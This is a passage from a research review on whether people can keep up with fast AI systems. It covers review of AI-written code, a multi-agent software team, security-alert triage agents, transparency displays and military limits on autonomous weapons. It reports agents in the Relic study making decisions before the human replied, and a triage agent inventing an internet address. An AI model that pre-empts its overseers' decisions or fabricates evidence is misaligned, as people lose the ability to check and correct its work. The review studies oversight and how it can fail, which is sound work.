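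Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up such errors if it merely copies existing tasks. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, because armed forces then cannot tell whether their tools are making things better or worse.

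## Studies of software and security teams that work with AI agents

Software companies routinely keep the kind of records that the Pentagon has not released. To change a program, a programmer submits a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can read, comment on and approve before it joins the shared code. The system logs when each step happened and who took it. AI agents can now write such changes in minutes, but a reviewer still has to work out what a change does and what it might break.

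### Twice as many changes for each reviewer

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double pull requests per engineer within a year. The developers reached it in the tenth month, when about 90% of pull requests carried the company's "created by AI" label.

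| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

Because the company also had more active developers, the total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

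If the percentages and the totals cover about the same periods, the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two thirds, not much more than the number of reviewers did. The number that no person reviewed rose ninefold. Each reviewer's capacity for close review seems to have hardly changed, and most of the extra pull requests were approved without comment or had no human review. Reviewers can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, but they would have needed much more time to read twice as many changes, each typically longer than before.

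Late in the study, the company also began letting AI review and approve some changes automatically. AI-written changes were as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same developer in the same month, and they took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval. The AI-written code may have been harder to understand in ways that the researchers could not measure.

### Why reversions say little about understanding

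The share of pull requests that were reversions, which undo an earlier change, usually because it caused a problem, fell slightly as AI use grew. Developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after one of their AI-written changes. He and colleagues treat these findings as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that counting reversions misses undiscovered faults, service failures and code that is hard to maintain.

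Reversions are an even weaker guide to whether people understand the code. Suppose an AI agent writes a correct function for calculating refunds, and a reviewer approves it without reading it. The function works, so nobody will revert it, even though no one at the company can explain it. If a later change to the tax rules makes it fail, an engineer will have to learn how it works while customers wait. A team that understands its code poorly may even revert fewer changes, because someone has to notice a fault and trace it to a particular change before undoing it.

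A company could test understanding directly by picking changes at random a month after they were approved and asking the people who approved them what each change does and which other parts of the program depend on it. This would resemble a SAGAT test, with the answers checked against the code.

Human review is also less common for heavily automated work in open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. That gap disappeared when the paper weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30%. But the rate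 for this category was only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so these contributors already worked with less review.

Reviewers increasingly use AI to keep up with AI-written code. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers had used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. Heavy review volume may lead people to adopt AI review, but the survey and interviews do not show that adopting it removes the volume problem. A reviewer who reads an AI summary of AI-written code may finish sooner but has less independent information for catching errors.

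### Joining an organisation of AI agents

Du and colleagues used Relic, a software team of eight AI agents, in a small study of what it is like for people to take part while agents keep working. Code review logs show how much people checked, but not what they experienced.

Each agent in Relic has a role, a private memory and a private workspace, and sees only information it has retrieved or others have shared. A run lasts 336 steps. On each agent's turn, a formula scores its possible actions on 32 features, such as progress and fit with its role, and the software selects one. A language model then writes any code or message the action needs.

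The agents can also change how the team works. After repeated failures, an agent may propose a rule, which the software starts enforcing if it passes validation and approval. In one run, changes to shared interfaces kept causing problems. An agent proposed a review rule at step 12, and the team adopted it at step 21 and amended it at steps 33 and 59. The software enforced the rule 211 times. If a person had learned the team's rules at step 25, their knowledge would have been out of date by step 33.

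Most of the research examined whether such rules improve the agents' work. In 360 runs with no humans on the teams, teams that could make rules fully met 19.8% of the groups of requirements they were given, compared with 14.1% for similar teams that could not.

The researchers designed three ways for a person to join the team:

- **P1** made the person another member, who talked to the agents directly and had to work out from the team's records what mattered and who was responsible for it.
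- **P2** added a "secretary", an AI agent that could pass on messages and delegate work, but the person still saw most of the team's activity.
- **P3** put the secretary between the person and the team. It summarised the work, asked for decisions and supplied the underlying evidence on request. If the person wrote that they did not trust a result, the secretary could turn this into a formal request for more evidence.

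Four members of the research team who had not helped build Relic or its interfaces tried P2 and P3. They explored work in progress, investigated what was delaying it, requested a change and answered requests for decisions. P3 was consistently easier to follow, but the participants' deliberation remained a bottleneck. The agents kept working while participants read and thought, and an agent with enough authority sometimes made the decision before the person replied. Pausing the agents prevented this but limited them to the person's pace.

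The walkthroughs are good evidence that these things can happen, since one case is enough to show that an agent can decide before the person does. The design makes such cases likely because the agents keep working and some have authority over the same matters as the person. How often this happens is unknown. Du and colleagues report no response times, no count of matters settled early and no test of what participants knew. Relic records what follows from each human instruction, so a later study could measure some of this.

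The finding that P3 was easier to follow is weaker, because it comes from the impressions of four members of the research team. If the two interfaces were equally good and the participants neutral, all four would still prefer P3 by chance one time in sixteen. An easy-to-follow summary can also leave out something important. Du and colleagues acknowledge that heavy filtering can hide serious disagreement, but the walkthroughs did not test whether P3 hid any.

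It is also uncertain how much of the remaining delay came from a temporal mismatch, which would persist however clear the information was. The researchers did not vary the agents' speed or test an even clearer display, so the display may have caused part of the delay.

### How security teams sort alerts

A security operations centre watches an organisation's computers and networks for intrusions. Its software raises an alert when activity matches a suspicious pattern, for example when a laptop contacts an address that criminals have used. In triage, the first round of sorting, an analyst checks the address's reputation, finds out whose laptop it is and looks at what else the laptop was doing. The analyst then closes the alert or escalates it for deeper investigation.

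According to Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, large security operations centres process tens of thousands of alerts a day, and very few are successful attacks. Analysts may never look at a closed alert again, so wrongly closing one can let an attack continue unseen.

AI agents can now do all of alert triage, though not always well. Tsegai and colleagues gave 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack to agents of five common designs. Each design missed at least 40% of the 225 alerts that belonged to the attack. The agents often closed an alert because a search had found nothing, even though they might have searched in the wrong place. A new design, in which separate agents propose a decision, challenge it and judge the dispute, missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

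The test was easier than real work in one respect. Two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have missed 2.2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms. The benchmark therefore shows that the older designs were poor, but not that the new one can find subtle intrusions.

*SIR-Bench* (2026) reports that another agent recognised 97.1% of real incidents and rejected 73.4% of false ones. The typical human rates it cites, 85–90% and 70–80% respectively, are background estimates, not results from analysts who handled the same cases.

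In SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), 79% of security operations centres used AI or machine learning, but only 36% had built it into a defined workflow. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. Most valued language models for repetitive work such as writing reports, but rejected them for core decisions such as analysing an incident. They used to worry mainly about false alarms, but now worried more that relying too much on AI would lead them to miss attacks.

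### Proposals without field results

Several publications recommend ways to divide this work, but none has measured the effect on analysts in a working security operations centre. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) proposes five levels of AI autonomy and illustrates them in a simulated network. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes software that would estimate an operator's mental load and adjust oversight to match. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) tests ways of showing an AI's confidence, but only in simulation; a study of 40 people is planned.

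*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) calculates that going from minimal to full review of alerts by analysts cuts the false-alarm rate from 12.6% to 0.7%, but also cuts detection from 97.1% to 88.5%. Detection falls because the model assumes that analysts recognise only 90% of the real attacks they review, so they dismiss some that the software found and can't recover any that it missed. An analyst who also searched for intrusions independently might do better than the model predicts.

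### Two studies of analysts at work

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono 2025), 167 professional analysts each judged 25 emails that employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked alone, and another saw a Microsoft AI agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it labeled malicious at the front of the queue. The experimenters planted two errors by the agent in each queue: a harmless email labeled malicious and a malicious one labeled harmless.

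Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed 46% of the malicious emails it had wrongly cleared, while analysts working alone missed 17% of such emails. The order of the emails may explain part of the difference, because the group with AI never saw a wrongly cleared email among its first five. The two groups made about the same number of mistakes on emails the agent had wrongly called malicious. Analysts who saw the verdicts seem to have checked emails more carefully when the agent called them malicious than when it cleared them.

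Bono concludes that the agent should close the emails it considers harmless without showing them to analysts. This is a limited form of the argument for removing human approval in cyber-defence. Analysts would then find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as people working alone, and 83% of the gain would come from not having to read the emails the agent closed. The 6.5-fold estimate assumes the agent makes no mistakes. If the agent catches 80% of malicious emails and the queue contains more of them, the gain falls to about threefold.

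But in the same results, analysts who saw a wrong "harmless" verdict still corrected it 54% of the time, while closing these emails automatically would correct none. If one cleared email in 20 is malicious, as in the experiment, analysts would have to read about 37 cleared emails for each malicious one they caught. This might be worthwhile at a bank but not at a small business. The study also comes from Microsoft, which sells the agent.

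*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a 14-month study in a university's security centre, where two of the researchers worked as analysts. The researchers built an agent that gathered evidence about an alert and drafted a report, but could not change any system or close the alert. Six experienced analysts, most of them students, chose to use it on 108 alerts between April and July 2026.

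The analysts used at least part of the agent's text in 91% of their final reports, but agreed with its verdict in only 67%. Much of the disagreement came from the analysts' local knowledge. They closed as harmless 26 of the 40 alerts the agent was unsure about. In 15 of the 26, a device had used a tunnelling service that looks suspicious on its own but is ordinary on a network full of students' own computers. One analyst also asked where an internet address had come from and found that the agent had invented it.

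The analysts actively used the agent's work, but the study can't show how many errors they missed, because nobody independently checked the verdicts. The analysts agreed with the agent in all 38 cases where it recommended no action. Those alerts may all have been harmless, or the analysts may have trusted reassuring verdicts too readily, as in Bono's experiment. The researchers also did not measure awareness or workload.

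The agent saved the three heaviest users an estimated 30–50% of their time, based partly on their recollection of how long the work used to take. One of them told Banstola and colleagues that it saved only about 40% because the agent could take a while to write its report. People sometimes had to wait for the agent, but the alerts did not need an immediate response.

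## Tests of displays, explanations and training that help people keep up

People fall behind an AI system partly because its output is hard to understand. Designers can try to make the output easier to understand without slowing the system down, either by showing the system's reasons on the screen or by teaching people beforehand how it behaves. People still need time to judge the information once they understand it, but both methods may leave them more time to do so.

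### What the display should contain

Many tests of displays meant to help people keep up with AI use a model from the US Army Research Laboratory. The model, set out in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), sorts what an operator needs to know about an AI agent into three levels, based on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness.

- **Level 1** is what the agent is doing and intends to do. The display shows the two craft, their routes and the goal.
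- **Level 2** is why. The agent chose the drone for its speed and avoided the northern channel because it is shallow.
- **Level 3** is what the agent expects, and how sure it is. The drone should arrive in four minutes and the boat in nine, but the vessel's speed is only an estimate.

Unlike Endsley's levels, which build on each other, these are separate kinds of information, so a display can leave one out. Chen and colleagues suggest that in an urgent case the operator may need only the proposed action and its expected result. In the harbour, the operator would then not have to read about the channel, but would also not see the mistake if the agent had used an old chart.

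The model aims to help people accept an agent's good advice and reject its bad advice, not to increase their trust. A good display should therefore lower people's trust in an unreliable agent. An operator who rejects a bad plan may still replace it with another bad one. Chen and colleagues expected extra information to add work, though software can offset some of it by doing calculations. For example, showing an arrival time saves the operator from working it out from distance and speed.

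### Agents that recommend plans

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested the model on students who directed several kinds of unmanned vehicle. For each mission, an agent offered two plans and marked one as its first choice. In three out of eight missions, outside information such as intelligence reports or the commander's intent made that first choice wrong.

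Each student worked with three displays. The first showed the agent's basic plan, the second added its reasons, and the third added its predictions and their uncertainty. With the third display, the students performed best and were most likely to accept the agent's correct recommendations and reject its wrong ones. They took no longer to respond, and their workload did not rise.

Reasons can help in such a task because the operator can check them against their own knowledge. In *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018) give the example of an agent that lists three constraints behind its plan, one of which the operator knows is unimportant. In the Air Force's second DASH exercise, a list of the factors behind each plan might have revealed that the software had no weather data. But the battle manager would have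 had to notice that weather was missing from the list, which is harder than noticing a wrong entry.

Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different interface. People again made the best decisions with the fullest display, and their workload did not rise, but this time they took longer to respond as the display showed more information. The new interface put the explanations in a separate area below the map, which may be why the extra reading slowed people down in this experiment but not in the earlier one.

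*Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, which reports on two studies of this kind, warns that showing uncertainty may make people find an agent less usable and trust it less. Less trust may be appropriate if the agent really is unsure.

The benefits of transparency may also depend on how much of the work the automation does. In two experiments reported in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, transparency helped people work with automated components of a plant. There was no such benefit in a third experiment, where the automation carried out whole procedures and had its own displays. AI that plans and runs an operation is closer to the automation in the third experiment.

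### Knowing what a robot is doing

Better decisions are only indirect evidence of better awareness. In two experiments with a simulated robot that accompanies an infantry squad, participants answered direct questions about what they knew.

In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) divided 45 students among three displays about a robot. The first showed the robot's current status, the second added information about the surroundings that helped or hindered it, and the third added the robot's predictions and their uncertainty. The students' answers to questions about the situation did not differ significantly between displays. The report still concludes that such displays could improve soldiers' awareness.

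In a later experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, each participant used four versions of the display while also watching for threats. The versions that included predictions helped people understand the robot's reasons and say what it would do next, but also showing uncertainty did not help further. Participants perceived basic facts equally well with all four versions.

The gain in understanding was small, accounting for about 6% of the variation in scores. The earlier experiment, with an average of 15 students per display, was probably too small to detect an effect of that size. The later one was more sensitive because it compared each person with themselves, so the two results are compatible.

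Wright and colleagues found that adding one detail to an explanation can undo its benefit. Their participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while doing several other tasks, and an agent sometimes recommended a change of route. The agent gave either no reason, a reason such as "dense fog ahead", or the reason and the age of the report, as in "dense fog ahead, 1 hour".

When participants knew little about the alternative route, seeing only the reason for a recommendation made them less likely to accept it uncritically and improved their choice of route. Adding the age of the report removed both gains. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues suggest that people found the age ambiguous, since fog reported an hour ago may or may not have cleared.

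Displays should still include dates. The age of the intelligence on the school in Minab mattered more than almost anything else in the school's record. A display may also have to show what the age implies, for example "last checked ten years ago, new imagery needed".

In a second experiment, where participants had information about both routes, the agent's reasons did little to help anyone and seemed to worsen the performance of people who had described themselves as prone to complacency.

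### Explanations that help novices and slow experts

In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) studied people working with an unfamiliar robot in the building game Minecraft. The robot gathered materials and made some of the parts for a house. The person could also gather materials and did all the building. The robot followed a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. One display gave no explanation, another gave the robot's current choice in a short phrase, and a third showed the whole tree with the active branch highlighted.

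First, 48 people watched the game and answered SAGAT questions every two minutes. Both explanations improved their understanding of how the robot made decisions, but only the tree improved their predictions of what it would do. Neither improved their perception of basic facts, probably because everyone could already see the game from the robot's viewpoint. Some of the questions were about which facts the robot took into account and what it would do if those facts changed, which suited the tree. The viewers also had no work of their own to distract them.

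Then 30 other people built the house with the robot against the clock. The researchers divided them into 17 experts and 13 novices by how fast they had built it alone, though even the novices had played for at least 20 hours. Novices finished sooner with the short phrase than with the tree or with no explanation. Experts were slower with explanations, and also when the display added the robot's guess about what they were doing.

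Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts could already predict a cooperative robot, so the explanations only distracted them. The groups were small, and the researchers divided the participants only after seeing that solo building times fell into two clusters. They also did not measure awareness during building, so the experts may have understood the robot better even though they worked more slowly.

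The robot always cooperated as its designers intended, so experts had little chance to benefit from understanding it. In a command post, people spend time reading explanations on every plan but benefit most when a plan is bad. If explanations add ten seconds to each of 100 plans and help someone catch one serious error, catching it takes about 17 minutes of extra reading. That may be too long during a missile attack, but it is very little when staff are choosing buildings to bomb next week.

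### Showing the world as well as the plan

Operators may learn more from seeing the situation for themselves than from studying the AI's proposal. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) asked people to decide whether a spacecraft orbiting Mars should land a probe along a proposed path. All participants saw six charts about the path, but some first saw the conditions, including dust storms and the positions of navigation satellites. Participants made their own decision, then saw the AI's and could change their minds.

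One group of 90 people worked with an AI that was always right. Before they saw its answer, those who knew the conditions gave the same answer as the AI in roughly 80–95% of cases, compared with 60–85% for those who did not. After seeing it, both sets of people agreed with the AI about 90% of the time. Their final decisions were therefore about equally good, although those who did not know the conditions relied more on the AI.

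Another 90 people worked with an AI that was right 60% of the time and failed in certain weather. Knowing which weather it failed in significantly reduced how often people accepted its wrong recommendations, but they still accepted about 40% of them. They also reported more effort and mental demand. Asking people to mark each chart of the proposed path as good, bad or uncertain had no significant effect on their decisions.

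The people who saw the conditions also saw the AI's assessment of whether those conditions were safe, which was always correct. Some of the improvement may have come from that assessment. Nobody had a time limit, so the experiment does not show whether people in a hurry would use the additional information.

Srivastava and colleagues used agreement with the AI as a rough measure of shared awareness, but this measure can be misleading. If an AI is right in six cases out of ten, a person who is always right agrees with it six times. A person who accepts four of its six right answers and two of its four wrong ones also agrees six times, but makes only six correct decisions out of ten. The share of wrong recommendations that people accept is a better measure.

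### Reading time and false trust

The experiments support parts of the main objection to explanations, which is that people have no time to read them and may come to trust the AI more without understanding it better.

| Experiment | Understanding or decisions | Time or effort | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | Better | No increase | Rose |
| Stowers and colleagues | Better | Slower responses, same workload | Rose for the agent's ability to analyse information |
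| Boyce and colleagues | No significant difference | Same workload | Rose only with the middle display |
| Selkowitz and colleagues | Better | Same workload | Rose |
| Wright and colleagues, reason with its age | No better than with no reason | – | Higher than with the reason alone |
| Paleja and colleagues, whole tree | Better understanding, but no faster building | Experts slower with explanations | People rated the robot as more intelligent |
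| Srivastava and colleagues, conditions shown | Fewer wrong recommendations accepted | More effort | No significant change |

Extra information often requires more time or effort, but it does not always slow people down. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Helldin and colleagues in which people classified targets more accurately when they saw how reliable the sensors were, but took longer and had a higher workload.

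An explanation saves time only if it shortens the check by more than it takes to read. An explanation that takes ten seconds to read saves the operator 20 seconds if it cuts the check of a difficult plan from 60 seconds to 30. But if an easy plan takes only eight seconds to check, the same explanation adds at least two seconds, even if it makes the check unnecessary. This may be why explanations slowed the Minecraft experts.

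Designers could keep explanations short and give more detail on request, but an operator who is wrongly confident in a plan has no reason to ask for it. The software would therefore have to display some warnings automatically, for example when an important data source is missing.

The clearest support for the worry about trust comes from the convoy experiment, where people who saw the age of the report trusted the agent more than those who saw only the reason, yet made worse choices. In the Minecraft study, both experts and novices liked the robot better when it explained itself, although the explanations slowed the experts down. Armed forces should therefore not choose a display by asking users which one they prefer.

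In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, students trusted the agent more with the fullest display and also became better at rejecting its mistakes, so more trust is not necessarily harmful. A person may reasonably trust an agent more because its display shows when its output is uncertain. Researchers can tell useful trust from misplaced trust by planting errors and counting how many of them people catch.

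None of these experiments varied how fast the AI worked. People in a hurry follow poor advice more often when the AI answers first, and they may skip an explanation that would have helped.

Explanations can also be inaccurate. The Minecraft robot did follow the tree on the screen, but many modern AI systems have no simple rules to display. Srivastava and colleagues note that two common methods for explaining machine-learning models can give very different explanations after a small change in the input. An operator who checks a plan against an inaccurate explanation may reject a good plan or miss the flaw in a bad one.

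### Learning how the AI behaves before a mission

People can study an AI before an operation, when reading doesn't take time away from decisions. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of doing this in a reconnaissance game. Each of 60 participants flew one aircraft while a rule-based agent flew another, and each pair had four minutes to identify as many targets and enemy weapons as possible. Beforehand, 20 participants read a six-page document about the agent, 20 practised with it for one round, and 20 did neither.

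The agent's aircraft could survive more damage, so it made sense to send it towards the weapons. People who had read about the agent or practised with it did this more in the early rounds, and the others began to catch up later. Preparation therefore helped people find a good division of work sooner, but it did not raise team scores significantly. Over four rounds, the average score was 1,287 for readers, 1,295 for those who had practised and 1,275 for the rest.

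Situation awareness was also similar in all three groups. But the SAGAT questions covered facts such as where the two aircraft were and how much damage they had taken. They did not test whether people could predict what the agent would do next, which is the skill the preparation was most likely to improve.

A separate three-question quiz did cover this. The prepared groups averaged about 1.85 correct answers and the others 1.50, which is what people would get by guessing if each question had two possible answers. The difference was not statistically significant, and three questions are too few to measure anyone's understanding well.

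People who learned by reading tended to leave the dangerous work to the agent and play safe, which protected their scores but made very high ones unlikely. Eight of them said they needed a round or two before they could apply what they had read. People who learned by practising were more willing to use the agent's automatic mode, but they reported more effort and frustration. Some people in the other groups avoided that mode because they did not understand it.

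Participants most valued knowing how the agent chose its targets and what it was good and bad at. Most found the exact formulas too complicated to use. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documents, structured practice and free experimentation.

Seven participants controlled the agent so closely that they neglected their own aircraft. They often became overwhelmed, and some failed the round. Training for fast systems may need to teach people when to leave the AI alone as well as when to intervene.

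The agent in this game never changed, whereas people who work with a real AI system might need to prepare again after each update.

### Reviewing the robot's behaviour afterwards

Armies hold after-action reviews, in which a unit discusses what it meant to do, what happened and why. A robot cannot easily join in, so Dallas, Qiang and colleagues built a replay that marks hazards, each robot's state and the person's own actions (*Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface*, 2025). In their experiment, 66 people supervised two robotic vehicles on a simulated search, reviewed parts of the mission using the marked replay, a plain screen recording or a spoken description, and then did a second mission.

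SAGAT scores rose by an average of 19% with the marked replay, 10% with the recording and 20% with the spoken description. The formats did not differ significantly in these gains or in task performance. Across all the formats, the average SAGAT score rose from 22 to 24 out of 30, but practice may explain the rise, since no group went without a review.

According to the paper's abstract, the marked replay nevertheless improved awareness more than the other formats. This claim is based on the 28 people with below-average scores in the first mission, who improved by 72%, 22% and 42% respectively. Even among them, the differences between formats were not significant. Percentages also exaggerate gains from a low start. A seven-point gain is a 70% improvement for someone who starts at 10 points, but only 30% for someone who starts at 23.

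### The Army Research Laboratory's proposals

Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025) propose a much larger change to the command post. Their design, OpsVision, uses virtual or augmented reality to place maps, data and plans in the space around the user. They report no user tests, so its benefits are still predictions.

The design organises information around goals. A commander who wants to keep a bridge open might see everything that affects the bridge in one place, instead of searching separate lists of vehicles, weather reports and enemy sightings. This could make projection easier, though it might also hide a threat that the designers had not connected with any goal.

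OpsVision would also turn data into a narrative that starts with an overview, lets the user explore the details and ends with a summary and recommendations. Stories are easy to follow and remember, but a smooth story can make a situation seem more certain than it is. Researchers could test this by planting a fact that contradicts the summary and counting how many users find it.

Staff would switch between a work mode for their own tasks and an integration mode for planning together, typically around a shared map. This resembles how a headquarters already works. With a fast AI, however, the situation could change a good deal while people work on their own tasks. A test should measure how long a team takes to agree on the situation after regrouping.

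Madison and colleagues expect AI to produce more plans and analyses in the same time and to reduce the staff needed. If half the staff handled twice the output, each person would have four times as much to understand. Even with a better display, people might then be no better informed than before.

Madison and colleagues also describe two briefings that help commanders check understanding today. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent. In a back briefing, they explain in detail how they will carry out their tasks, including the risks and timing. Madison and colleagues expect AI to change current command practices but do not propose a version of these briefings for AI.

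Before an operation, an AI planner could state its goal, its limits and the data it will use, and the commander could correct any mistakes. If the planner reported having no weather data, the commander would learn of the problem before it produced any plans. One briefing could cover hundreds of plans, and the commander could take time over it because the AI would not yet be acting.

An officer's restatement of an order is good evidence because the same officer carries out the order. In an AI system, a language model might write the restatement while other software makes the plans, so a correct restatement would not guarantee that the plans follow it. An exercise could test whether the briefing helps by giving the planner one wrong assumption, then comparing how many of the resulting bad plans officers catch with and without the briefing.

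## Proposals that change who decides and when

A commander who corrects an AI planner's assumptions before an operation has less to work out once it starts. Several proposals go further by changing which decisions people make, or when they make them, on the premise that people will not follow every step a fast system takes.

### Setting limits beforehand

Under outer-loop control, people make most of their decisions in advance, because the National Academies committee does not expect someone on the loop to catch a fast system's errors in time. For example, a commander might let a system shoot down drones without approval for each interception, but only over an area of 100 square kilometres, for the next 30 minutes and with at most four interceptors. The commander would also have the system stop if it lost contact with the command post.

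The US Department of Defense also relies on limits. Its *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the time, area and other constraints that its commander and operator intended. If the weapon can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator.

The commander needs less awareness of each interception but has to project further ahead. If civilian aircraft enter the area at random, once every four hours on average, the chance that none arrives is 88% during a 30-minute permission and 37% during a four-hour one. Doubling the area would roughly double the arrivals and lower the chance for the 30-minute permission to 78%. Short permissions over small areas are safer, but renewing them takes up time the commander was trying to save.

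Many drones in the war in Ukraine operate under a very short permission of this kind. According to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), software takes control for the last 500 metres of the approach. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers that distance in 18 seconds, so the operator's view of the target has little time to go out of date.

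Automatic limits matter more than a stop button if the system is fast. If a faulty system fires an interceptor every 20 seconds and people need three minutes to notice, agree and switch it off, it will fire nine times. A limit of four interceptors would end the firing after 80 seconds even if nobody noticed. The five-second trading pause of 2010 was also automatic, whereas Knight Capital had no automatic control to stop its orders.

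But such limits prevent only errors that would exceed them. A system can mistake a light aircraft for a drone while staying within its permitted area and number of interceptors. Ramos, who led an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, writes in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026) that he thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean but not in close ground combat. A person in an upstairs window may be hanging out laundry or preparing to shoot, and a commander can't express that difference in a time limit or a map.

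People also have to watch the results to know when to change the limits. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials from three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to WSKG's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects is a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

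### Making only some decisions wait

Another approach is to let the system carry out most actions immediately but hold back those that could do lasting harm. The Pentagon has applied this kind of rule to its own programmers since 8 September 2026. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to security-critical or safety-critical functions, in addition to the normal code review and testing.

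Whether an action can be reversed doesn't determine how much harm it does. Nobody can take back a fired flare, but that rarely matters, whereas patients may die during a ten-minute hospital power cut even though the power can be restored. To decide whether to require a check, a designer could compare the harm it would prevent with the harm the delay would cause. Let p be the chance that a recommendation is wrong, c the chance that the person catches the error, H the harm if nobody does, and D the harm from the delay. If the person rarely rejects good recommendations, a check is worthwhile when p × c × H is greater than D. With p at 5% and c at 50%, H has to be more than 40 times D. For a reversible action, H includes only the harm done before somebody reverses it.

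Suppose a system makes 240 recommendations an hour, 10% of them irreversible, and each check takes 45 seconds. Checking only the 24 irreversible ones takes 18 minutes, which leaves one operator 42 minutes of every hour for other things.

If the sorting software labels 5% of the irreversible actions as reversible, 1.2 an hour go ahead unchecked, or about 14 in a twelve-hour shift. The chance of at least one in any hour is 71%. The operator would not notice, because the review time would fall only from 18 minutes to 17.

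In the last row of this table, the software is more cautious. It misses only 1% of the irreversible actions but also sends the operator 20% of the reversible ones. The waiting times come from the queueing formula used earlier for the drone footage.

| Sorting software | Sent to operator per hour | Review time per hour | Average wait for a check | Irreversible actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
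| Perfect | 24 | 18 minutes | 19 seconds | None |
| Misses 5% | 23 | 17 minutes | 18 seconds | 1.2 an hour |
| Misses 1%, with false alarms | 67 | 50 minutes | Nearly 4 minutes | 1 every 4 hours |

Caution slows decisions. An operator who is busy 50 minutes of every hour can't handle a sudden increase in work, and a four-minute wait may be too long when the target is moving.

A missed action is dangerous only if the recommendation was also wrong. If 5% of all recommendations are wrong, the 1.2 missed actions an hour would include a wrong one about every 17 hours. An operator who catches half of the errors in the other 23 would still approve a wrong one about every two hours, so better checking would prevent more errors than better sorting. These estimates change if the same bad data cause both mistakes. For example, software that mistakes a manned vehicle for an abandoned one may recommend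 destroying it and also classify the action as harmless.

Sorting also means that the operator sees only 24 of 240 actions and misses most of what led up to them. If they need 90 seconds to catch up and judge each one, the 18 minutes become 36. Several reversible actions can also add up to an irreversible result. The software might send away a tanker, then an escort, then a radar aircraft. The operator could recall each one, but by the time anyone notices, the strike force is short of fuel and unprotected.

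### Matching the pace to the people

Pacing determines when decisions reach people. The system can pause before certain actions, release its recommendations in batches, or limit its output to what its reviewers can handle.

If the agents in Relic paused, they could go no faster than the person, but the extra time can be useful. People in *Deciding Fast and Slow* rejected more wrong predictions when they had longer to answer. They were answering separate questions, though, so the result does not show how long a pause people need to regain their awareness of a running operation.

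A pause helps most if new information arrives during it, as it probably would have in the Tornado case. It does little for an analyst who has only an old database entry to look at.

Batching related recommendations saves the time people spend getting back into a subject. Suppose each check takes 45 seconds, 20 to recall the context and 25 to make a judgement. Ten related recommendations then take 270 seconds together instead of 450 separately, and an operator can check about 133 an hour instead of 80. But if the system releases a batch every five minutes, each recommendation waits two and a half minutes on average before anyone sees it. Batching would therefore suit a list of buildings to strike next week much better than a group of approaching aircraft. People may also approve a whole batch without reading it.

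One operator can make 80 checks an hour, but the cap should be lower because requests arrive at random, and at a cap of 80 the backlog would grow. A cap of 56 an hour would keep the operator busy 70% of the time, with an average wait of 1 minute 45 seconds.

At the software company that He and colleagues studied, capping pull requests per reviewer at the old number would have meant giving up about half of the new output. That loss may be reasonable for code that handles payments, but few companies would accept it for an internal web page.

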